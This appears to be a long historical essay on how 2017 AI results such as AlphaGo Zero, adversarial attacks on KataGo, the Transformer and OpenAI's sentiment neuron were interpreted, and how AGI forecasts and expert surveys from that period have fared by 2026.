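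Hanson answered with an analogy. If large terrorist attacks happen occasionally, one attack doesn't show that they are becoming more common, because each day without one is slight evidence that they aren't. The logic is correct, but applying it requires an estimate of how often to expect the event. Hanson didn't say how many simple programs would have to beat complicated ones before he changed his mind.

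### Evidence that would change a reader's mind

Another commenter asked what would convince Hanson's supporters that foom was likely. One supporter named a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complicated. The supporter wrote that AlphaGo Zero might belong to such a trend but provided little evidence as a single data point. Hanson agreed that such a trend was the most relevant kind of evidence.

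One commenter replied that AlphaGo Zero was more like a third or fourth data point, because neural networks had already transformed image recognition and Atari games. This is reasonable if the hypothesis is that neural networks are widely useful. But the cases weren't independent, because they all benefited from the same advances in training and hardware. The well-known Atari programs also didn't use tree search, unlike AlphaGo Zero. The commenter conceded that there had been no comparable success in unsupervised learning, where a system learns from raw data without labels or rewards.

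A few years later that success came with language models, which learn mainly from raw text and gained a very wide range of abilities from a fairly uniform design. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay from about 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much of the essay also applied to OpenAI's GPT-3, which had beaten many specialised programs with a simple design and a lot of computing power. Hanson's supporter had asked for this kind of record, and it counts against Hanson's claim that broad ability requires a complicated combination of tools.

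But it doesn't vindicate Yudkowsky on human knowledge. In 2017 a commenter called entirelyuseless2 pointed out that people learn most of what they know from other people, and predicted that any general AI would have to do the same. Go was different because everything relevant was on the board. Language models fit this prediction very well because they depend on human writing, which is nearly the opposite of how AlphaGo Zero learned.

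### Beating a superhuman Go program

Before the Lee Sedol match, AlphaGo had what Silver called "delusions", in which it misjudged the board for many moves in a row. He said the team had erased them by relying more on reinforcement learning and less on human knowledge, though he accepted there would always be weaknesses. Outsiders couldn't search DeepMind's program for weaknesses, but they could search KataGo, which trains in much the same way.

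Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and could use KataGo's network to predict the replies. Under a scoring rule designed for computers, the first version won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game. After the researchers blocked this trick and trained again, the second version exploited a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo form a ring around a group of the program's stones, then captures the whole ring without KataGo detecting the danger.

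| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, passing trick | None | 99.9% |
| KataGo, ring attack | None | 100% |
| KataGo, ring attack | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| KataGo, ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Copy of AlphaZero, separate study | None | 90% |
| Copy of AlphaZero, separate study | 800 | 65% |

When it searches 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. The attacking programs were weak players that lost to human amateurs. Training them took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the passing trick took only 0.13 percent. Human experts could learn the ring attack and use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

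These results show the limits of Anthony's explanation of why self-play is stable. Search corrects a weakness if self-play leads to the relevant positions and the search detects the danger in them. KataGo apparently met few such rings in training, and even searching 10 million positions per move often didn't reveal the problem. The Dota bot had failed in the same way when visitors led its creeps in circles. These programs were superhuman against people playing normally, but not necessarily against opponents looking for a flaw.

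### MuZero, mathematics and reasoning

With MuZero, DeepMind stopped supplying the rules for the program to use in its search, and MuZero learned for itself to predict what its moves would lead to. *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (2021) cites the MuZero paper, whose title calls this "planning with a learned model". MuZero matched AlphaZero at board games and set records on Atari games. It still had to practise on the real games, so it depended as much as ever on unlimited access to a simulator. Its best Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of play at normal speed.

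Mathematics offers some of the same advantages as Go, because a program called a proof checker can confirm that a formal proof is correct. AlphaProof, a close descendant of AlphaZero, solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and DeepMind published its method in 2025. Its network proposes steps in a proof, a tree search explores them, and the proof checker Lean checks whether the attempt has succeeded. AlphaProof has no opponent, so it doesn't learn by self-play in the strict sense. Another model had to translate a huge number of problems into formal language to give it enough practice.

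Language models that reason in ordinary text use less of the method. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through rewards for correct answers, without worked examples from people. Its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek tried tree search but gave it up, partly because a sentence can continue in many more ways than a game of Go. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, but like AlphaProof, R1-Zero started from a model that had already learned from human text.

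Developers clearly kept one practice from 2017. They let a system make a great many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, then train it on the attempts that succeed. We can't tell from the 2026 proofs of famous conjectures alone how much of AlphaZero's method is still in use, because a checker accepts a valid proof however a system found it.

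## The Transformer and the sentiment neuron, 2017: results whose importance showed later

Language models have come much closer to general ability than any game-playing program, and they build on two results from 2017. In April OpenAI reported that a network trained only to predict the next character of product reviews had learned to tell praise from complaint. In June eight researchers working at Google published the Transformer, a new design for translation programs. Researchers noticed both results immediately and made good use of them, but there is little sign that people looking for steps toward AGI counted either as one. A year later OpenAI combined the two ideas in a model called GPT.

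### How attention works

Most translation programs in 2017 used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary from each word to the next. The computer can't start on the tenth word until it has finished the ninth, so extra processors don't help much. Information from an early word can also be lost in the steps between it and a later one. *Transformer*, Google's announcement (Uszkoreit, 2017), gives the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the…", where the meaning of "bank" depends on whether the last word is "road" or "river". A recurrent network can connect the two words only by working through everything between them, whereas the Transformer compares them directly.

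The comparison is a calculation called attention. Researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks, and Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent part. Their formula is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The network turns each word into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. If one word's query matches another word's key, the second word is relevant to the first and contributes its value. Q, K and V hold these lists for all the words, and d is the length of a key.

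Suppose the text is just "the river bank", each key has four numbers, and the network is updating "bank":

1. The query for "bank" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The keys are (2, 1, 0, 0) for "river", (1, 0, 0, 1) for "bank" and (0, 1, 0, 1) for "the".
2. The network multiplies the query by each key, number by number, and adds up the results. This gives 4 for "river", 2 for "bank" and 0 for "the".
3. It divides by √4, which leaves 2, 1 and 0. Without this step, long lists would produce huge scores and make training difficult.
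4. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. The weights are now 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to 1.
5. The values are (1, 0) for "river", (0.5, 0.5) for "bank" and (0, 0) for "the". Imagine that the first number stands for water and the second for money. The weighted average is (0.79, 0.12), so the new version of "bank" has much more to do with water than with money.

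Training finds all these numbers, and in a real network they rarely have such tidy meanings. The Transformer does eight calculations of this kind side by side, passes the results through a small ordinary network, and repeats the process over six layers. Attention does not account for word order, so the designers added numbers to each word to mark its position. While the program writes its translation, it blocks attention to later words, so each new word depends only on the earlier ones.

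An attention layer can process all the words in a sentence at once, but it has to compare every word with every other. If a list of 512 numbers represents each word, Vaswani and colleagues' formulas give about 1.3 million operations for a 50-word sentence, against 13 million for a recurrent layer. For a 1,000-word text, attention needs about twice as many operations as the recurrent layer, though it can still do them in parallel.

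### Translation scores and training cost

BLEU measures how much a program's translation overlaps with human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table gives scores for translating English into German and French, along with the number of operations used in training, in billions of billions. An ensemble is a group of networks that combine their predictions.

| System | German | French | Cost, German | Cost, French |
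|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 | 140 |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Mixture of experts | 26.0 | 40.6 | 20 | 120 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base version | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big version | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The base version trained for 12 hours on eight graphics processors, and the big one for three and a half days. For French, the big version took less than a fifth of the computation used to train the best earlier single network. For German, it took about as much as its rivals. The base version took less and still beat every earlier system at German, but it did worse than all the others at French. Published scores for the big version vary slightly because Vaswani and colleagues gave 27.5 for German and 41.1 for French in their conference abstract.

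Vaswani and colleagues also tried the design on parsing, dividing a sentence into its grammatical parts. With 40,000 training sentences it scored 91.3, just behind the best comparable system's 91.7, although researchers had built specialised parsers for decades and the team had barely adjusted theirs. With about 17 million more sentences, it reached 92.7. The parser was a new four-layer network of the same design, so nothing learned from translation carried over, although Uszkoreit wrote that "the same network" had outperformed all but one earlier approach to parsing. The paper's own table lists two better systems, with scores of 93.0 and 93.3. The experiment showed that the design was useful for more than one task, as Relation Networks had been, but each trained system was still narrow.

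### A network that learned sentiment from prediction

The sentiment neuron was a different kind of evidence, because a single network learned to detect sentiment without being trained to do so. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews, about 38 billion characters, with no sentiment labels. The network processed one character at a time and predicted the next. Training took about a month on four graphics processors.

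After the network read a text, the values of its 4,096 units formed a summary of it. To find out what the summary contained, the researchers left the network unchanged and trained a simple classifier to label film-review sentences as positive or negative from those 4,096 numbers. The classifier was right 91.8 percent of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard benchmark. The previous record, set by an ensemble of 30 models, was 90.2 percent. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), 232 labelled examples were enough to match that record, while the earlier systems had trained on 6,920.

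The researchers then noticed that the classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and that one of them tracked sentiment almost by itself. Using only this unit's value to classify IMDB film reviews gave the right answer 92.3 percent of the time. Using all 4,096 units raised accuracy only to 92.9 percent, while the best existing system scored 94.1. Fixing the unit's value also changed the text the network generated. A positive value produced reviews such as "Best hammock ever!", while a negative value produced mostly complaints, with some cheerful sentences among them.

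Radford and colleagues considered it an open question why one unit had come to represent sentiment so neatly. They thought the most likely explanation was that sentiment helps with prediction. If a reviewer is angry, "waste of money" is a more probable ending than "highly recommended", so a network that detects the anger makes fewer errors.

The skill was less reliable outside product and film reviews. On Yelp reviews of businesses, the network scored 95.2 percent, slightly below the 95.6 percent of a simple method that counts short phrases. After about ten labelled examples, adding more barely improved the network, which Radford and colleagues called a "capacity ceiling". It was poor at judging how similar two picture captions were in meaning. On long documents, it also tended to lose information from the beginning and reflect the last few sentences.

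A later analysis, *Interpretability and feature representations*, found that removing the sentiment neuron hardly hurt a classifier, and that 100 randomly chosen units could do better than that neuron. The neuron was therefore less special than its name suggests, but this strengthens the more important finding, because it means that learning to predict characters had spread information about sentiment widely through the network.

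### What people made of them in 2017

When OpenAI reported the sentiment neuron, it came close to announcing the research programme that led to GPT. It said it was "very surprised" by the result and believed it to be "a general property of certain large neural networks" that learn to predict what comes next. It recommended larger models and a broader range of text.

OpenAI's announcement of the sentiment neuron was widely read. Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* lists 603 points for it on Hacker News, second among OpenAI's posts that year and ahead of the post about the Dota 2 match, which got 510. Fanatical Futurist's *An AI backed by Elon Musk just evolved to learn by itself* (2017) predicted that true learning without labels would be a "quantum leap". Futurism's *The Sentiment Neuron* called such learning the dream of machine-learning researchers and suggested using it in virtual assistants.

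The most far-sighted discussion was a practical one on the forum of fast.ai, which runs a deep-learning course for programmers. In *Transfer Learning with OpenAI's Unsupervised Sentiment Neuron?*, someone asked whether the network's weights might be useful for other text tasks. The first reply was that the network would probably fail outside its own domain, as the paper had warned. But participants then suggested using it to extract context-dependent descriptions of words, or continuing to train the whole network on a new task. Both methods set records in early 2018, the first in ELMo and the second in ULMFiT, whose co-author Jeremy Howard had co-founded fast.ai.

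The Transformer impressed specialists just as quickly. NeurIPS (2017), the conference that accepted the paper, published its peer reviews. One reviewer called the work "already the talk of the community" and reported that many people were trying to reproduce it. The same reviewer, who had reimplemented the system, found none of the underlying techniques strikingly new and credited the way they were combined. A second reviewer wanted proof that the design handled long sentences better, as the paper's theory implied. In *Issue 47* of Import AI, Clark gave the Transformer a short item and correctly predicted that such research would supply "generic neural network building blocks" for larger models. In March 2019, *Transformer Networks for State of the Art Natural Language Processing* (2019), a post by a blogger who had just studied the design for a university course, described it as perhaps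 the most groundbreaking deep-learning result of 2017.

AGI doesn't come up in the peer reviews, the two laboratories' announcements, Clark's item, Futurism's article or the fast.ai thread. This small sample leaves out the comments on Hacker News and nearly all of r/singularity, where somebody may well have linked the results to AGI. Still, the contrast with PathNet is large, since that paper mentioned AGI in its first sentence and journalists repeated it.

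Clark reported in June a "growing intuition among researchers" that studying large amounts of text wouldn't give an AI a rounded common sense. DeepMind and others were therefore teaching programs to connect words with objects in simulated 3D worlds. In July, Clark quoted François Chollet, the creator of the programming library Keras, in *Issue 52*. Chollet argued that deep learning's only real success depended on large amounts of human-labelled data, and he considered this "a very long way from human-level AI". Most systems of the time did depend on such data, but the sentiment network had needed very few labels, and only for its final classifier.

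Readers had dismissed next-character prediction before. In the 2015 LessWrong thread *The unreasonable effectiveness of recurrent neural networks*, members discussed an essay showing that small recurrent networks could imitate Shakespeare and computer code. One member allowed that simple techniques with a lot of computing power might be a sign that AGI was easier than people thought, but insisted this result was "in no way a step towards AI" because it used well-known methods. A method's novelty has little to do with how much it can achieve, as OpenAI's experience with Dota also showed. Another commenter pointed out that experts can underestimate progress as easily as overestimate it.

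### From prediction to GPT

The recurrent network in the sentiment experiment struggled to retain information over hundreds of characters, and it was slow to train because it processed text in order. OpenAI had reported these weaknesses or could easily see them, and the Transformer addressed both. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of the sentiment paper, recalled in a 2023 interview that his group recognized this the day after the Transformer paper appeared and switched to the new design. Hindsight may have shaped his account, but the group did publish GPT only a year later, in June 2018, with Radford as first author.

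GPT used only the half of the Transformer that writes text, and OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in a collection of books. Researchers then trained it a little further on each task they wanted it to do.

| Model | Parameters | Training text | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment network, April 2017 | About 82 million | 82 million product reviews | Learned sentiment from prediction |
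| GPT, June 2018 | 117 million | About 7,000 books | Set records on 9 of 12 language tasks after further training on each |
| GPT-2, February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages | Attempted tasks without further training |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 175 billion | About 300 billion tokens | Picked up new tasks from a few examples in its instructions |

GPT had only about 40 percent more parameters than the sentiment network and trained on perhaps a tenth as much text, although it went through that text a hundred times. Its training took about one petaflop/s-day, an eighth of the compute OpenAI had used for the one-on-one Dota bot. The gain from 2017 to 2018 therefore came mainly from the new design, the more varied text and the further training on each task. Radford and colleagues had written in 2017 that a model trained on books, mostly romance and fantasy, couldn't be expected to preserve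 the exact sentiment of a review. After further training, GPT scored 91.3 percent on a film-review benchmark, almost exactly matching the sentiment network.

Scale mattered much more after 2017. Training GPT-3 took about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute, and many researchers had expected the returns from scale to fade long before that. GPT-3 was still an unreliable assistant, because it had learned to continue text from the web, where a question is often followed by another question instead of an answer. In 2022 OpenAI had people write good answers and rank the model's attempts, then used reinforcement learning to favour the kind they preferred. From 2024, developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Most language models in 2026 still use a form of the Transformer and begin training by predicting text, but much of their usefulness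 comes from these later stages.

### What a careful reader could have seen

People underread a result when they infer less about general intelligence from it than it supports. To decide whether people underread these two, we have to set aside GPT-3 and consider what a reader could have learned from the papers by the end of June 2017.

Vaswani and colleagues had a design that suited parallel hardware, beat the best translation systems and, with little adjustment, nearly matched the best parsers. Radford and colleagues had shown that training a network only to predict text, which needs no labels, could produce a skill useful on a task it had never trained for. Unlabelled text is also far more plentiful than labelled data. A reader who put the papers together could have expected a Transformer trained to predict varied text to learn more skills than the sentiment network had, and could have suggested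 watching for that experiment.

The same reader had no good reason to expect GPT-3. Vaswani and colleagues reported that "bigger models are better", but in their tests a network with more than three times as many parameters, trained for three times as long, scored only 0.6 BLEU points higher than the base version. Adding two layers slightly lowered the score. The sentiment network had reached a limit on Yelp reviews, and sentiment is one of the easier things to detect in a review. People who ignored both papers when thinking about AGI read too little into them, but a forecast of general models within a few years would have gone well beyond the evidence.

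Many other papers looked as promising at the time. The best example is "One Model To Learn Them All", which seven of the Transformer's eight authors wrote in the same month. It described a single network that learned eight tasks together, including image recognition, captioning, speech recognition, parsing and translation. Clark gave it more space than the Transformer and welcomed his readers to "the era of giant frankenAIs". It was the natural choice for anyone interested in generality. But the network was well behind the specialized systems of the time, with 21 BLEU points on English to German and 86 percent on a version of ImageNet where the best systems reached 95. Clark correctly predicted that people would gather huge datasets and train single models with a broad range of abilities. They did so with Transformers, and few researchers took up the patchwork design of "One Model".

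Capsule networks, which Fast Forward Labs put first in its highlights of the year, had an attractive theory. An ordinary image network can detect an eye, a nose and a mouth without taking enough account of how they are arranged. Sabour, Frosst and Hinton grouped units into capsules that represent an object's position and angle as well as its presence. A nose capsule sends its output mainly to a face capsule for which the other parts predict the same position. The network made about 5 percent errors on overlapping handwritten digits, against 8 percent for an ordinary network. On small colour photographs it made 10.6 percent errors, against about 3 percent for the best systems of the time. Repeatedly comparing the predictions was slow, and in 2019 Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google reported that existing chips and software ran capsule networks inefficiently. Capsules never became a standard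 part of large image systems.

Readers could have spotted some of these differences in 2017. The Transformer beat the strongest existing systems on a large, established benchmark and made better use of the available hardware. "One Model" and capsule networks had more ambitious ideas about generality, but they did worse than ordinary systems on the harder tests in their own papers. The sentiment neuron would have been harder to judge. It too did worse than simple methods when tested on restaurant reviews instead of product reviews, and its promise depended on OpenAI's still untested guess that a larger network and broader text would fix this.

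## AGI dates offered in 2017 and how they have fared

In 2017, people offered dates for AGI ranging from the late 2020s to the 22nd century, though that year's results didn't justify a confident date. They were often forecasting different things. As of December 2026, most of those dates are still in the future, but we can score many forecasts that the same people made about particular tasks. Machine-learning researchers were about right on the overall pace over the first few years, but their forecasts for mathematics were decades too late.

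### Dates and definitions

The best-known date was Kurzweil's. He had long predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he repeated this in 2017. In the test, judges exchange text messages with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which. Kurzweil treats passing it as reaching human-level intelligence, so his definition of AGI doesn't require physical skills. He has a $20,000 bet on 2029 with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, under rules that require two-hour interviews. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute conversations. The bet's test is much harder, but Kurzweil's date looks far more reasonable than it did in 2017.

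Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, belonged to a community that expected it fairly soon. He helped survey people at an AGI conference in 2009, and most of them expected human-level AI within the coming decades, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). A prediction that broad is hard to get wrong, and the results depend heavily on who is asked. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) pointed out that 72 of the 170 people in another well-known survey had come from an AGI conference and might be predisposed to expect AGI early. He instead asked AI experts, roboticists and non-experts when a computer might carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median answer for a 50 percent chance was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among roboticists and 2039 among non-experts.

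Forum members seldom committed to a date for AGI. In the MetaFilter thread *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, TypographicalError, who worked in machine learning, wrote on 16 October 2017 that they felt certain AGI was "not 5 years" away, but that this certainty was worth nothing. The forecast was correct, though OpenAI released ChatGPT only six weeks after the five years were up. Griffin's suggestion that PathNet might bring AGI in the late 2020s is still unresolved, and he didn't define AGI.

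### One survey, two dates

Katja Grace and four colleagues ran the most careful survey of the period, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They published it in May 2017, but the respondents had answered in May and June 2016, before any of the results in the five cases. The team wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied.

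Most respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) would arrive, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The full question, published in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), was about when this would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

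A smaller group estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do any job better and more cheaply than people. Their average forecast was a 50 percent chance within 122 years, by 2138.

These answers can't both be right. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, so full automation can't come later than HLMI. Yet the respondents put it 77 years later. Using simple medians instead of combining everyone's probabilities narrows the gap to 50 years (40 years for HLMI and 90 for full automation).

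The order of the questions probably explains part of the difference. People in the second group first estimated when four jobs would be automated: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named a job they expected to be automated especially late, and finally gave a date for all jobs. Someone who has just put the automation of AI research 50 years away must choose a later date for all jobs. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* discusses this explanation and a few others, such as that people think of physical work when they hear "occupation" but not "task".

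Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked for the year in which HLMI would have a 50 percent chance, the median answer was 40 years away, but when they asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the median was 30 percent. Where respondents had studied made an even bigger difference. Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with one from North America. Walsh asked experts about a much easier target, "most professions" instead of "every task", but they chose about the same dates. Many respondents seem to have made up a number on the spot, and 2061 is a rough summary of their guesses.

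### Brundage's scorecard

Forecasts for a single year are easier to check. In January 2017 Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published a list of them with a probability for each, and a year later he graded himself in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). He used the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For example, Brundage gave a 70 percent chance to an impressive result in transfer learning. None came, so this forecast adds (0.7 − 0)², or 0.49. If one had come, the forecast would have added (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

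| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Probability | Came true? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human-level AI | 95% | Yes | 0.0025 |
| No human defeats AlphaGo | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Best median Atari score is 300–500% | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| Much more efficient learning on Atari | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Best median Atari score is 400–500% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Best mean Atari score is 1,500–4,000% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
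| Superhuman scores in Labyrinth | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Speech recognition essentially solved | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| A top-three StarCraft bot uses deep learning | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Superhuman score on Montezuma's Revenge | 70% | No | 0.49 |
| Impressive transfer learning | 70% | No | 0.49 |

Brundage reported a score of 0.22, "slightly better than chance but not great". His sum mistakenly includes a secondary forecast that he had decided not to count, and without it the score is 0.21. But he called his success in the first row of the table a "freebie", and his success in the second row a freebie in retrospect. Without these two rows his score is 0.26, a little worse than answering 50 percent every time.

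Brundage did best when he extended a trend. To forecast Atari scores, he plotted the best results of earlier years, continued the lines by eye, and read off a range. The scores are percentages, with random play at 0 and a professional game tester at 100. In late 2017 a system called Ape-X reached a median of 434 percent. His three forecasts of Atari scores have an average squared error of only 0.12.

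Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems. Marc Bellemare, an Atari specialist who helped with the grading, thought all three forecasts would have failed if the systems had been compared using equal computing power. Rainbow, the best system that used about as much computing power as the earlier ones, reached 223 percent. If we mark the three forecasts as false, Brundage's overall score rises to 0.30. He had set no limit on computing power, so it is fair to count them as successes. He correctly predicted what laboratories would achieve with whatever machines they could get, but not how much the algorithms would improve.

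All four of the forecasts Brundage got wrong were too optimistic. For speech recognition and Montezuma's Revenge, he concluded that he had deferred to a few bullish experts. Many of the people he talked to worried about AI's effects on society, some of them because they expected fast progress. For transfer learning, he had relied on how "hot" the subfield seemed. He later realised that researchers often crowd into a problem because it is difficult and interesting, which is no reason to expect a quick solution.

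The forecasts Brundage missed were in areas where large advances did come, one to five years later than he expected. In 2018, programs passed human scores on Montezuma's Revenge, and DeepMind's AlphaStar, which used deep learning, beat a StarCraft professional 5–0. Transfer learning also advanced rapidly that year, with ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT. Brundage had guessed that this progress would come from progressive networks or elastic weight consolidation, methods in the same family as PathNet, but it came from work on language. The advance he forecast in speech recognition came in about 2022.

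### How the researchers' task forecasts turned out

Grace and her team also asked about 32 narrower tasks, and each respondent estimated dates for four of them, chosen at random. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 by February 2023. Alexander counted 11 in the essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, published the same year, and the two disagreed only about the school essay task.

The table compares some of the forecasts with the time each task took, counting from 2016. For mathematics, the scoring runs to 2026.

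| Task | Years until a 50% chance | Years it took |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 3 | More than 6.5 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 | 3 |
| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 5.6 | More than 6.5 |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person | 7.8 | 6 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 8 | More than 6.5 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 8.2 | 5 |
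| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 9.6 | 7 (disputed) |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 33.8 | About 9 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which to prove | 43.4 | About 10 for the proofs |

Translation had to be good for most kinds of text and most popular languages, including difficult ones such as Czech and Arabic. Both scorers thought AI still fell short of this in 2023. Today's language models very probably meet the standard, since it is that of a fluent amateur rather than a professional, so the forecast date of 2024 was close.

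The dispute about essays is mostly about timing. Levermore's cutoff was February 2023, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-4. The essay also had to pass plagiarism detectors. Either way, the researchers' date of 2026 was at most a few years too late.

The surveyed researchers expected AI to progress much more slowly in mathematics than it has. They predicted that AI would match the best students in the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported a model that scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, where the best human had scored 90. The researchers also predicted that AI would be able to come up with and prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals in 2059. In 2026 AI systems proved famous open conjectures, which is harder than proving most of the theorems in those journals. People had already posed these conjectures, so the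 proofs don't show that AI can come up with such theorems, but AI has managed the harder half of the task more than thirty years early. Among researchers asked for probabilities instead of dates, AI Impacts reported a median chance of 5 percent that AI would manage either mathematical task within ten years.

The researchers were too optimistic about robots. They expected machines to fold laundry by about 2022, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found this spring that robots still struggled in unstructured environments. However, the same report describes widespread use of self-driving vehicles, so the forecast that AI would be able to drive a truck by 2027 is at least plausible.

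Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 for the survey. He counted ten successes by then and estimated that the experts had expected about nine. They would have done worse if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, or to come one and a half times as fast.

The experts predicted the overall pace well, but individual tasks less well. Giving all 32 tasks the same probability, 31 percent, would also have scored 0.21. The experts did know something about the order, because the score worsened to 0.31 when Levermore shuffled their dates among the tasks at random. His method also rounded their probabilities down, which counts against them slightly.

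Grace's team repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with mostly new respondents, who did much worse. ChatGPT came out three months later, and Alexander reports that judges credited it with five of the tasks, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The respondents also predicted that AI would win at poker in 2027, although an AI had beaten top professionals in 2019. Alexander suspects that people choose a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem and give much the same number whenever they are asked. Between the two surveys, six years passed and the typical forecast date moved back by three. If he is right, the 2016 respondents were accurate partly by luck.

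### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

In mid-October 2017 Yudkowsky published the essay that gave the MetaFilter thread its title. He argued against people who planned to start work on AI safety once some event showed that AGI was near. He expected no such event, or at least none that everyone would recognise.

Yudkowsky started with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky concluded that people hold back because they fear looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false, but when an alarm sounds, everyone learns at the same time that they can leave without embarrassment.

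Yudkowsky gave several reasons why AGI would come without a clear warning. Inventions can seem far off even to their inventors: Wilbur Wright guessed in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew in 1903. Researchers judge the future by how hard things are with their present tools, and most of them don't know what the most advanced groups know. People who are sure that AGI is distant also tend to become less sure when asked for specifics. At a conference, Yudkowsky had asked a panel to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. After a silence, one panellist chose a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test common sense through pronouns. An example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the program must work out what is too big. The panellist was narrowly right, since language models reached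 about 90 percent in 2019, soon after the two years had ended.

A LessWrong commenter illustrated the general point with a 20-sided die. If you roll it until you get a 1, then before every roll, including the last, you expect to need 20 more. The comparison is apt if AGI depends on a single unpredictable discovery, but less so if it comes from steady improvement, which people can sometimes extrapolate, as Brundage did with Atari.

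On MetaFilter, a member called zabuni objected that AI had "the exact opposite problem", since people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than zabuni had been alive. Another, thelonius, complained that Yudkowsky offered a couple of anecdotes without discussing how typical they were. Both objections were fair, because a list of inventions that arrived early proves little without a list of those that arrived late or never. The surveys are better evidence, but their results are mixed. The 2022 respondents made the mistake Yudkowsky described, while those of 2016 got the general pace about right.

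A member called panic doubted that an AI connected only to the internet could do much in the world. To buy wire from a factory, it would have to find a supplier, negotiate and avoid being swindled, and panic thought people learn such things by dealing with each other in person. AI agents now shop online. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) mentions one company, Instinct, whose founder reports about $1 billion a year in transactions. Buying from a website is easier than negotiating with a factory, but language models have learned a great deal about human customs from text, which panic thought impossible.

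ChatGPT came closer to being a fire alarm than Yudkowsky expected. Within six months of its release, worrying about AI had become respectable enough that the heads of leading laboratories signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and people checked, notes that researchers' median date for HLMI fell by 13 years, to 2047, between the 2022 survey and the next one in 2023. But ChatGPT did not convince everyone, as a fire alarm is supposed to, and experts still disagree about whether AGI is near.

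The most substantial reply came from Sarah Constantin, who worked on applications of machine learning and thought AGI was further away than Yudkowsky did. She admitted that when people pressed her for dates, her guesses contradicted one another. But she was confident that one claim was false: that strong AI would arrive in five to ten years and need no concepts beyond those already published in 2017. She gave three reasons:

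- On most benchmarks, performance rose in proportion to computing power, which suggested steady progress in one area after another and cast doubt on how much better algorithms had helped.
- Systems were very weak at applying what they had learned to a new problem.
- She believed intelligence would need something more like concepts or models of the world than the pattern recognition of neural networks.

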